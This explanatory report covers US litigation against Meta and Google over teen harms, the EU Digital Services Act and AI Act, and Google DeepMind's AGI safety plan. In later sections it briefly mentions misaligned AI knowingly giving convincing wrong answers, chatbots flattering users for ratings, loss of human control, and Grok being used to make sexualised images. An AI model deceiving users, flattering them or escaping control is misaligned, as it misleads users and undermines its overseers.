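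Appeals courts disagree most sharply about recommendation algorithms. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), TikTok had promoted a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who then unintentionally hanged herself. The Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expressive activity, which Section 230 does not cover. The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms* (2025). The plaintiff's father was one of nine people whom a white supremacist murdered at a church in Charleston in 2015. She argued that Facebook's ranking had helped radicalise the killer by showing him extremist material that kept him engaged. The court held that choosing which posts to show, and in what order, is part of a publisher's work, so Section 230 barred the claim.

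*Anderson* may help plaintiffs less than it seems to. If a recommendation is the company's own expression, the company can try to defend it under the First Amendment.

### One plaintiff in Los Angeles

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles trial was a 20-year-old Californian known in court as K.G.M., or by her first name, Kaley. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), an NPR story, describes the case as a test for about 2,000 other lawsuits. TikTok and Snap were also defendants but settled with her before the trial.

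Kaley's lawyers focused on endless scrolling, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters, and compared the apps to a digital casino. She testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had. She said she had developed depression and body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with imagined flaws in one's appearance, as she compared herself with others and used filters to change how she looked. The jury also saw an internal Meta document that read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13.

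Mark Zuckerberg told the jury that keeping young users safe had always been a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. That question is sensible for most products, but it is a poor defence here because the plaintiff's whole case was that she had kept using the apps compulsively while they made her miserable.

Meta and Google had stronger arguments about causation. Kaley's medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. The companies said there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. Google added that YouTube is a streaming service, not a social media site.

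The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in Kaley's harm, not whether the apps had created her problems. California's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that is more than remote or trivial, and it need not be the only one. Abuse at home and careless design could therefore both qualify. On March 25 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share is 70 percent, or $4.2 million, and Google's is 30 percent. This division of responsibility between the companies is not an estimate of how much of her depression each caused.

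Meta responded that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". This is defensible for teenagers in general, since nobody has isolated one app's share of the national trend, but it does not address a claim about one person whose history the jury had spent five weeks examining. The verdict provides little evidence about other teenagers, because Kaley began much younger than most users and used the apps far more intensely than many. A few cases like hers are compatible with the small average effects that researchers found when they paid adults to leave Instagram.

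The verdict may be overturned on appeal. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Kuhl refused in early June to overturn it or order a new trial, that Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and that Google also planned to appeal. During the trial, defence lawyers often objected, with some reason, that the questioning was straying from design into content. When Kaley compared herself with other people on Instagram, she was looking at pictures they had posted, and an appeals court may find those pictures harder to separate from the design of the feed than the jury did.

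### New Mexico's verdict and order

The day before, a New Mexico jury had returned a verdict against Meta on a different question. The state had sued under a consumer protection law that forbids misleading the public. The jurors had to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used Meta's platforms because the company had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. They found 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The penalty was for keeping families uninformed, and the jurors did not have to find that any of those children had been injured.

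Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard three weeks of evidence without a jury on whether Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone, such as the right to clean air. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court could stop the pollution but not close the factory. Biedscheid adopted the comparison and used it to rule against Meta in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), filed on August 6. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution, which spread into schools, hospitals and police work.

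Meta had argued that many things damage teenagers' mental health in New Mexico, and that other apps are more popular. In a 2024 survey, 73 percent of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57 percent used TikTok, compared with 50 percent for Instagram and 20 percent for Facebook. Biedscheid accepted both points but held that neither excused the company. Under New Mexico law, a cause must have a significant link to the harm but need not be the only explanation for it. A defendant is also responsible for the full harm it causes to unusually vulnerable victims, so the state's poverty and high rates of childhood trauma were no defence.

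He had weaker evidence on the size of the contribution. Zachary Ward, a health scientist who testified for the state, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students. He estimated that 21 percent of the 11- to 17-year-olds with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. The standard formula for a share of this kind is

share of cases due to exposure = p(r − 1) / (1 + p(r − 1))

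where p is the proportion of teenagers exposed and r is how many times likelier exposed teenagers are to have the problem. Suppose that 60 percent are heavy users and that heavy users are 1.5 times as likely to be depressed. The share is then 0.3 / 1.3, or about 23 percent.

The result is only as accurate as r. If depressed teenagers turn to social media more than others do, as Candice Odgers suspects, r will be above 1 even if social media harms nobody. Ward adjusted for the other factors the survey recorded and also drew on published studies with stronger designs, but a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the depression or the heavy use came first. His estimate also covers all social media, not just Meta's apps.

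Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental illness. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the studies together with testimony from doctors, teachers and former employees. He added that even without the percentages, he would have expected features that put a number on popularity and encourage use at all hours to increase anxiety, depression and lost sleep. A judge in a civil case can reasonably decide this way, because the state only has to show that its account is more likely true than not, but his finding does not settle the scientific dispute about how large the effect is.

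The evidence on sexual predators was more direct. In an internal test in June 2019, 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. An employee wrote in 2020 that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 percent of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state had asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). The judge shortened the state's 15-year plan to five years and reduced the total to account for the part other companies had played.

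He also ordered changes to the product for users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta must stop most notifications overnight and during school hours, and hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them. It must limit these users to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day, which would affect only fairly heavy users. Meta may not recommend a minor's account to an adult stranger, and it must prevent its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with minors.

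Biedscheid refused to order any change to autoplay, endless scrolling or the ranking of posts, although he found that all three contribute to addictive use. He reasoned that these features determine how users see other people's posts, so an order to change them could violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta was also the only company in court, and its competitors use the same features, so an order against Meta alone might damage its business while its users moved to other apps. He called for legislators or regulators to deal with the whole industry.

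Meta lost on both cause and control. Judge Biedscheid found that it had contributed to the harm, and he took many of his measures from Meta's own proposals. But for the features that critics consider most harmful, he accepted a version of the remit claim, much as the *Evans* court had done for General Motors in 1966. This leaves some tension in his judgment, because he held Meta responsible for the effects of a design that he said the court could not make it change. Instead, he ordered Meta to show teenagers a banner about safety tools at least once a week, and to show new teenage users a screen about safe use every day for their first month. If the scrolling is as hard to resist as he found, a banner will probably not do much.

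The psychologist Sophia Choukas-Bradley told ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) that she was disappointed the judge had left those features alone, though she supported hiding like counts. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, called the judgment historic but complained that decades-old laws still limited what his office could do, according to KANW (2026), a public radio station. Meta has said it will appeal, and the five-year period for the changes pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond.

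### The settlement with 47 states

Twelve days after the New Mexico order, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began a trial against Meta in Gonzalez Rogers's court in Oakland. They accused the company of designing features that addict children, hiding the risks, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. On August 25, the states' lawyers questioned Adam Mosseri about the "Take a Break" feature. Michigan Public (2026) reports that they accused him of promoting it publicly when very few teenagers used it. The next morning, the two sides filed a settlement covering 47 states. Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day, before Zuckerberg could testify.

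Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years, depending on whether companies such as TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026), so even the larger amount averages less than 1 percent of that revenue a year.

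The product changes may matter more to teenagers than the money. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) and its Massachusetts counterpart list the main changes. The table matches them to the design levers they affect and to the New Mexico order.

| Agreed change for users under 18 | Design lever | New Mexico order |
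|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day across both apps, unless a parent lifts the limit | Total time | 90 hours a month |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block | Hours of access | None |
| No notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or in school hours | Notifications | Nearly the same |
| Pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use, and after 60 and 90 minutes in total | Stopping points | None |
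| Like counts hidden | Display of popularity | Hidden unless a parent agrees |
| No filters that mimic cosmetic surgery | Image filters | None |
| Prompts offering to turn off autoplay | Autoplay | Refused |
| Option of a feed that is not personalised | Feed ranking | Refused |
| Better detection of users under 13 and under 18, without requiring government ID | Age checks | Improvements within the limits of federal privacy law |

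Meta had already tried or debated several of these measures. It had hidden like counts in Project Daisy, lifted a ban on the surgery filters, and offered breaks as a setting that hardly anyone turned on. The settlement makes breaks automatic. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) stresses that these restrictions are legally binding, so Meta cannot drop them as it could its own policies. An independent auditor will check compliance.

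The strongest measures apply to time and notifications. Teenagers get only a choice over autoplay and ranking, and the record of "Take a Break" suggests that few will use it. The measure on like counts falls in between. The California office describes a ban on showing them, but PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta must hide them by default, which could let users turn them back on. Nobody has measured the whole package's effect on teenagers' mental health. Hiding like counts brought only a small benefit in Daisy, so it is unlikely to do much by itself. A default time limit could do more, but teenagers might spend the saved hours on TikTok.

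The settlement tries to address that last problem, which had also worried Biedscheid. If competitors agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The states would then also receive the rest of the money, which gives them a good reason to pursue Meta's competitors. The Daily Journal reports that Gonzalez Rogers doubted this would happen, since those companies were not part of the case. She also worried about ways around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents are unwilling or unable to supervise them. But she said she would not prolong such complicated litigation "for a tweak".

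Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and neither the jury nor the judge decided whether the states' accusations were true. Meta had strong reasons to settle even if they were false. The four states were seeking about $200 billion in penalties (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*), and two juries had already found against the company that year. The settlement is therefore weak evidence that Instagram causes depression. It is much better evidence that Meta can silence notifications and limit teenagers' time, because the company agreed to do both within about six months.

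Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some observers object that the states obtained concessions that would have been unconstitutional as a law or a court order. Gonzalez Rogers's earlier ruling gives this objection some support. In 2023 she held that Section 230 barred claims over the lack of default time limits, and in 2026 she approved a default limit of two hours. The two decisions are consistent because a company may agree to something that a court could not impose on it. But teenagers also have free speech rights, and they were not parties to the agreement. A 17-year-old who uses Instagram to organise a protest may lose access after two hours, and only a parent can restore it.

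Others thought the terms were too lenient. Florida helped lead the original investigation but did not join the settlement, which its attorney general called a "weak payoff attempt", according to *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm* (Eastman, 2026). Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, told Jackson that the settlement was not perfect but included many of the protections her group had been fighting for.

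The privacy group EPIC notes that thousands of suits by school districts and individuals continue despite the settlement. More than 1,300 school districts have filed public nuisance suits against social media companies, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M*. The plaintiffs will still have to prove their own injuries, and Meta can dispute in each case that it caused them.

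### Why polarization has not reached a jury

None of these verdicts, orders or agreements concerns polarization, and a similar lawsuit over it would face obstacles at almost every step, starting with finding someone who has an injury. Kaley had depression and years of medical records, but a voter who has come to despise the other party is not ill, has probably lost no money, and may well think the feeling is justified. Few such voters would want to sue, and a court would have no obvious way to compensate them.

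Proving causation would be harder still. The experiments on feed ranking found little or no effect on affective polarization. No jury could find that Facebook was a substantial factor in one voter's hostility when cable news, family and the candidates also influenced that voter. Any large contribution from Facebook would probably be indirect, and a plaintiff could hardly trace an injury through the decisions of so many politicians and journalists.

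A state could avoid the need for an individual victim by suing over a public nuisance, as New Mexico did. But New Mexico could point to crowded emergency rooms and police officers overwhelmed by reports of abuse. A state suing over polarization would need to show a comparable public burden and that it was a highly probable result of the company's design. Political violence is the most likely candidate, but it is rare and always committed by someone else, so its link to the platform is hard to prove. *M.P. v. Meta Platforms*, which concerned nine people killed by an avowed white supremacist, was about as strong a case of this kind as anyone is likely to bring, and Section 230 still barred it.

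A remedy for polarization would raise the greatest legal difficulty. Meta can silence notifications or hide like counts without changing which posts a person sees. To reduce polarization, it would have to change the ranking itself, which Biedscheid refused to order even to protect children. The posts affected would be political speech by adults, which American courts protect more strongly than almost any other kind. The officials asking for the order would often be politicians with an interest in which posts were ranked lower. Attorneys general from both parties could agree on protecting children's sleep, but they would be unlikely to agree on which political posts are too hostile.

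The remaining possible claim is deception, the basis of the New Mexico jury's verdict. Meta's cautious wording has protected it here, because Nick Clegg and Zuckerberg mostly said that social media was not the primary cause of polarization, which the evidence supports. A state would have to find a narrower statement that was false and show that it misled people about the product.

The lack of a verdict on polarization is therefore very weak evidence about whether platforms contribute to it. American courts are designed to decide who injured whom, so they are badly suited to judging a small effect spread over a whole electorate. A legislature, by contrast, can require a company to assess and reduce a risk to society without anyone having to prove a personal injury.

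## European laws that assign societal risks to the company

In October 2022 the European Union adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest online services to look for risks their products pose to society and to reduce the ones they find. Because the law makes addressing these risks partly the company's job, a company can no longer argue that they are a matter only for parents, voters or governments. It can still argue that its product does not cause a particular harm, or that no available change would help.

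### What Articles 34 and 35 require

The duties cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of its population. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X all qualify. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), the DSA, requires each of them to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

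Article 34 requires the company to assess risks that come from the design of its service or "from the use made of" it. When Andrew Bosworth of Facebook said that individual humans choose what to believe, he was describing how people use the product, so the company has to assess the risks from that too.

The Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, lists four groups of risk. The first is the spread of illegal content, and the second is harm to fundamental rights such as privacy and free expression. Third, companies must assess "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on civic discourse, elections and public security. The fourth group covers gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. The list does not name polarization, though it fits under civic discourse. A company could write at length about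 civic discourse, covering fake accounts and false voting dates, without asking whether its ranking makes users dislike the other party.

In each assessment, the company must examine how its recommender systems, content moderation, terms of service, advertising systems and data practices affect the risks. An assessment that discusses only what users post is therefore incomplete.

Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the company has found. The Act's examples include "adapting the design, features or functioning of their services" (quoted in AlgorithmWatch, 2023) and testing and changing the recommender system. The company must also consider how its measures affect fundamental rights, so it can't simply bury political posts. The standard is a little like the one in *Larsen*, where the court asked carmakers for reasonable care against foreseeable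 injuries. But judges could compare a steering column with what other engineers were building, while AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, finds the DSA "remarkably quiet" on how a platform should carry out its assessment.

### Audits, data and fines

Every year each platform must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance, and it must publish the audit and its own risk report. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The audit is a real check, but the company chooses the auditor. An auditor who tests whether a company followed its own method may also approve a risk assessment in which the company asked the wrong question.

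Access to data could matter more. Article 40 lets researchers vetted by a national regulator obtain internal data to study systemic risks, and the detailed rules for requests took effect in October 2025. The academics who studied Facebook in 2020 had to rely on Meta's cooperation, but vetted researchers in Europe now have a legal right to request data, including data on how a company tested its ranking. They still cannot make a platform change anyone's feed, so the Act does not enable the regional experiment that would help measure indirect effects on polarization.

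The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can also order a platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. A regulator with that power could have asked Facebook for its results on the "downstream" term without relying on Frances Haugen's copies.

Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). At that revenue, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

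### What the platforms wrote about themselves

The first risk reports appeared in November 2024. *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (Bernard, 2024) noted that Meta sorted its risks into seven categories and added an eighth for deceptive and misleading content. The Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that many companies had focused on content that users produce and neglected their own design. It criticised Facebook's and Instagram's assessments for failing to meaningfully consider how Meta's features might encourage harmful use. Although the assessments had this gap, Meta had by then spent years studying like counts, beauty filters and reminders to take a break.

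TikTok was more forthcoming in its 2025 report, which acknowledged that recommendations based on a user's interests may narrow what the user sees, and that watching many similar videos may harm well-being even if each video complies with the rules. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examined how the company dealt with this problem. TikTok classed it as a matter of well-being, although critics often blame the same narrowing for polarization. That choice is defensible, since Nyhan and colleagues found that reducing like-minded content on Facebook left hostility unchanged. TikTok also repeated the old argument about user choice in this legally required report, writing that risks to adults may arise from "the way some Adult Users use the Platform".

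The ratings are harder to defend. TikTok gave one set of scores to a broad category that also includes dangerous challenges and social comparison. It rated the risk medium-high before safeguards and medium after. Its main safeguard against repetition is software that spaces out similar videos, but TikTok does not say how much repetition it tolerates. As evidence for the lower score, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that the spacing software works on videos that do not break the rules, so removals do not show whether it succeeds. TikTok measured its tools for users by how many people adopted them, much as Meta did with "Take a Break".

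Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk assessments mentioned Grok, the AI chatbot built into the platform. Users can ask Grok to alter photographs, and in late 2025 and early 2026 people used it to undress real women and children in them. Vergnolle cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. In one of the assessments, X had classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". A company that writes its own assessment can leave out a risk by deciding that it belongs to a different product.

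*Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes* (Reich and Calabrese, 2025) reviews what Meta, Google, TikTok and X wrote about risks to democracy in their first round of reports. A sequel by the same two civil society groups, Liberties and EPD, covers the second round and concludes that without measurable transparency and proper evaluation, the framework will "struggle to operate as an effective instrument of democratic risk governance". A useful report would show how changing the company's ranking affected users' hostility, but the Act does not clearly require companies to run that test.

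### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's quickest success concerned TikTok Lite, an app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. The app gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and TikTok had not assessed the risks before the launch. The Commission opened proceedings that month and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards scheme from the EU permanently. The case was unusually easy because TikTok had skipped a step that the law plainly requires and the scheme was new and small.

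The table gives the main actions against social media platforms that bear on the risk duties or on researchers' access.

| Date | Service | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | TikTok Lite | Rewards for watching | Closed with a binding commitment |
| December 2025 | X | Blue checkmarks, advertising data, researcher access | €120 million fine, under appeal |
| Early 2026 | X | Sexualised images from Grok | Investigation open |
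| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| April 2026 | Facebook, Instagram | Children under 13 | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | Facebook, Instagram | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | TikTok | Protection of minors | Preliminary finding |
| November 2026 | TikTok | Ranking of the "For You" feed | Preliminary finding |

A preliminary finding is more like a charge than a verdict, and the company can inspect the evidence and reply. In February, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. It makes similar complaints about Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), saying that Meta's time limits for teenagers are easy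 to dismiss and that its parental controls work only for parents with the skill and patience to use them. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommendations depend less on engagement. The judge in New Mexico refused to order changes to these features.

The November case examines the ranking itself more closely. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026), officials said they had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos on subjects such as sadness and dieting that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They said that TikTok's software for spacing out similar videos was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.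 TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

Outsiders cannot yet judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. The tests seem to have measured what the feed shows, and a feed full of sad videos does not prove that viewers become depressed. TikTok may have better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which revealed that TikTok had kept about 10 percent of its users as a control group, without the changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A comparison that large might show fairly precisely how well the changes worked.

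None of the findings in the table concerns polarization, but the proceedings that the Commission opened against Meta in April 2024 touch on it. The Commission suspected, among other things, that Meta's practice of showing people less political content might endanger civic discourse. A platform that shows its users less political content to calm them could therefore be investigated for doing so.

### Vague duties and lawful speech

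In *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (2025), the legal scholar Rachel Griffin describes the values that the Digital Services Act (DSA) protects as vaguely defined and contestable. Julian Morgan bases an argument about fairness on this vagueness in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). European law allows an authority to punish a company only if the rule was clear enough for the company to know what it had to do. The DSA never mentions infinite scroll or autoplay and does not define addictive design. The Commission could have issued guidelines on addictive design, as it did on elections in 2024 and on the protection of minors, but it went straight to individual cases. Morgan expects the findings against Meta to fare badly in court for this reason, though he thinks the harm is serious and action overdue.

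His objection seems strong against a fine for leaving autoplay on, but it is weaker against the charge that Meta failed to assess autoplay, because Article 34 requires companies to examine their design and Meta knew that its critics considered the feature harmful. He also suspects that the Commission is mainly seeking a bargaining position. In X's case, about seventeen months passed between the preliminary findings and the fine. A similar delay would put decisions on addictive design in 2027 or later, with appeals to follow.

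American officials object that the law amounts to censorship. President Trump used that word about the fine on X, and a few weeks later the State Department imposed sanctions on five people, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton (BSS, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*, 2026). In September 2026 the US Justice Department backed X's court challenge and complained that the Commission was trying to control American companies outside its jurisdiction (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

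*European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) gives three grounds for the fine: a misleading checkmark, and faults concerning advertising data and researchers' access. None of these depended on anyone's opinions, so the charge of censorship fits the fine poorly. In July the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the faults, though X's appeal continues.

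The charge has more force against the risk duties. A regulator that asks a company to show fewer lawful videos about sadness is influencing what people see, even if nobody deletes a video. European officials reply that platforms themselves threaten free expression by removing too much. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* interprets this as a tactical rebuttal to Washington. The reply is fair but limited, and it would be less reassuring if the Commission ever ordered changes to how political posts rank. The safer remedies apply regardless of subject, such as breaks or a feed that relies on what users say they want. The DSA already requires large platforms to offer at least one feed that does not use a profile of the user.

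There is little evidence that the DSA has made Europeans better off. The first official report on systemic risks found "massive risks" but considered the platforms' management of them generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. The report drew on data from the platforms. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the report, objects that it summarises the companies' measures without examining whether they work, and names no best practices although the DSA calls for them. The findings the Commission issued against TikTok and Meta within the following year also cast doubt on the report's favourable assessment.

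### Australia's age limit

Under a simpler Australian rule, platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X have had to take reasonable steps since December 10, 2025 to stop people under 16 from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, so this law too puts the duty on the company. But that duty is to check ages, and a platform that fulfills it can still show a 16-year-old the same endless feed as before.

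The Australian rule is easier to enforce because a regulator can count accounts without defining systemic risk. In January 2026 the government said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure does not show how many children opened new accounts or moved to other apps, or whether any of them felt better. According to a March 2025 article on Verfassungsblog, the difficulty of defining "social media" could make such bans ineffective. The law also does not cover adults, so it does not address polarization.

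### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also uses the term "systemic risk" but defines it more narrowly. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, roughly those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through products other companies build on the model.

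The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Because the Act mentions "society as a whole", AI developers cannot make a blanket claim that societal harm is outside their remit.

A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Its chapter on safety names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

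- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It is the only risk on the list that resembles critics' complaints about social media. But it describes a strategic effort to influence people, so a feed that makes voters angrier because anger gets comments would probably not qualify, nor would a chatbot that flatters its users because they rate flattery highly.

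The Code is less strict about other societal harms. Its examples include concentration of power and risks to public mental health, democratic processes, economic security and freedom of expression. A developer must consider whether its model poses such risks, but it must fully assess and reduce them only if it concludes that they are systemic. In practice, this lets the developer decide how much to cover, as X did when it left Grok out of three reports.

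The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, who had opposed several of Facebook's internal proposals on polarization, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

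The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so there is no enforcement record to compare with the one for platforms.

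Some harms fall outside these duties whatever the Commission does. A companion app that makes lonely people dependent on it may run on a model well below the training threshold. Other parts of the Act might apply. It bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm and, since December 2026, AI tools that undress people in photographs. But no developer would have to assess emotional dependence across society because of such an app.

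Harms that accumulate across many models are the hardest to assign to any one developer. If chatbots from ten developers each displace a few jobs in every office, or each nudge public debate slightly in the same direction, each developer can truthfully report that changing its own model would make little difference. Under the Act, each developer reports on its own model, so a risk of this kind could be missing from every report.

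## Google DeepMind on structural risk and OpenAI on persuasion

In April 2025, four months before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect, Google DeepMind left structural risks out of a research plan for making very capable AI safe, and OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers it tests for before releasing a model. Both companies wrote that much of the remedy lies outside the company, though neither denied that the harms could be real.

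### DeepMind's four risk areas

The research plan is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Google DeepMind describes as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Two of the plan's authors had already written about structural risk. Allan Dafoe co-wrote the 2019 essay on the idea, and Rohin Shah had commented online on what the word "structural" implies about blame.

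The plan deals only with severe harm, meaning events bad enough to significantly harm humanity. It groups risks by the kind of remedy they need.

| Risk area | How the harm arises | Example | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the AI system to cause harm | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | It gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Yes |
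| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing it | It overloads a power line that needs maintenance | No |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact in a harmful way | AI gradually takes over political and economic decisions | No |

Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms from such interactions that nobody could have prevented just by changing "one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls". They leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well for AI as it does for people, but they leave out structural risks because a developer would find them much harder to deal with.

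Misinformation falls into two of the four areas. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the company's blog post about the plan, gives spreading inaccurate information as an example of misuse. The plan itself counts persuasion by bad actors as misuse, but it also lists misinformation among the structural risks. It therefore covers a propagandist who uses a chatbot to deceive voters, but not a public that slowly loses track of what is true because careless people post millions of AI-written articles.

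### Why the plan leaves structural risks out

The plan gives two reasons. Structural risks are a much bigger category, and each one often needs its own approach. They are also "much harder for an AI developer to address", because they often require new norms or institutions. The second reason does not claim that developers are unable to address these risks.

Shah and colleagues add that much of their technical work will help with structural risks anyway. If researchers learn how to train a model towards any target they choose, governments can hold developers to standards that are hard to write down precisely. A law against chatbots that manipulate voters, for example, would achieve little if no developer knew how to train a model to comply. This is a sensible point, but the research helps in this way only if governments pass such laws.

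A later passage describes structural risks slightly differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and that develop slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. It warns that people may need a broad political discussion just to agree on what would count as a solution. It then gives examples, some of which may not be severe enough for the plan in any case:

- For individuals, AI entertainment and companions could distract people from real relationships and pursuits. AI could also take away the sense of achievement that people get from work, and leave them unsure which information to trust.
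- For societies, humans could gradually lose control as AI takes on more political and economic responsibilities. Misinformation and inequality could make democracies harder to run, and surveillance could help dictatorships last. If everyone relied on the same AI assistant for moral decisions, a society's values could stop changing. AI systems might also become conscious, which would raise the question of how people should treat them.
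- Between countries, AI could upset the balance of power, for example by making it easier to attack a rival and deny it.

One developer could do much more about some of these risks than about others. No company can determine the balance between attackers and defenders, but a company that sells an AI companion decides how strongly the product encourages people to keep talking. If everyone relied on one assistant for moral decisions, its developer would have more power over the problem than anyone else. That example doesn't fit the plan's own definition well, because changing that one system might prevent much of the harm.

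### Polarization as a structural risk

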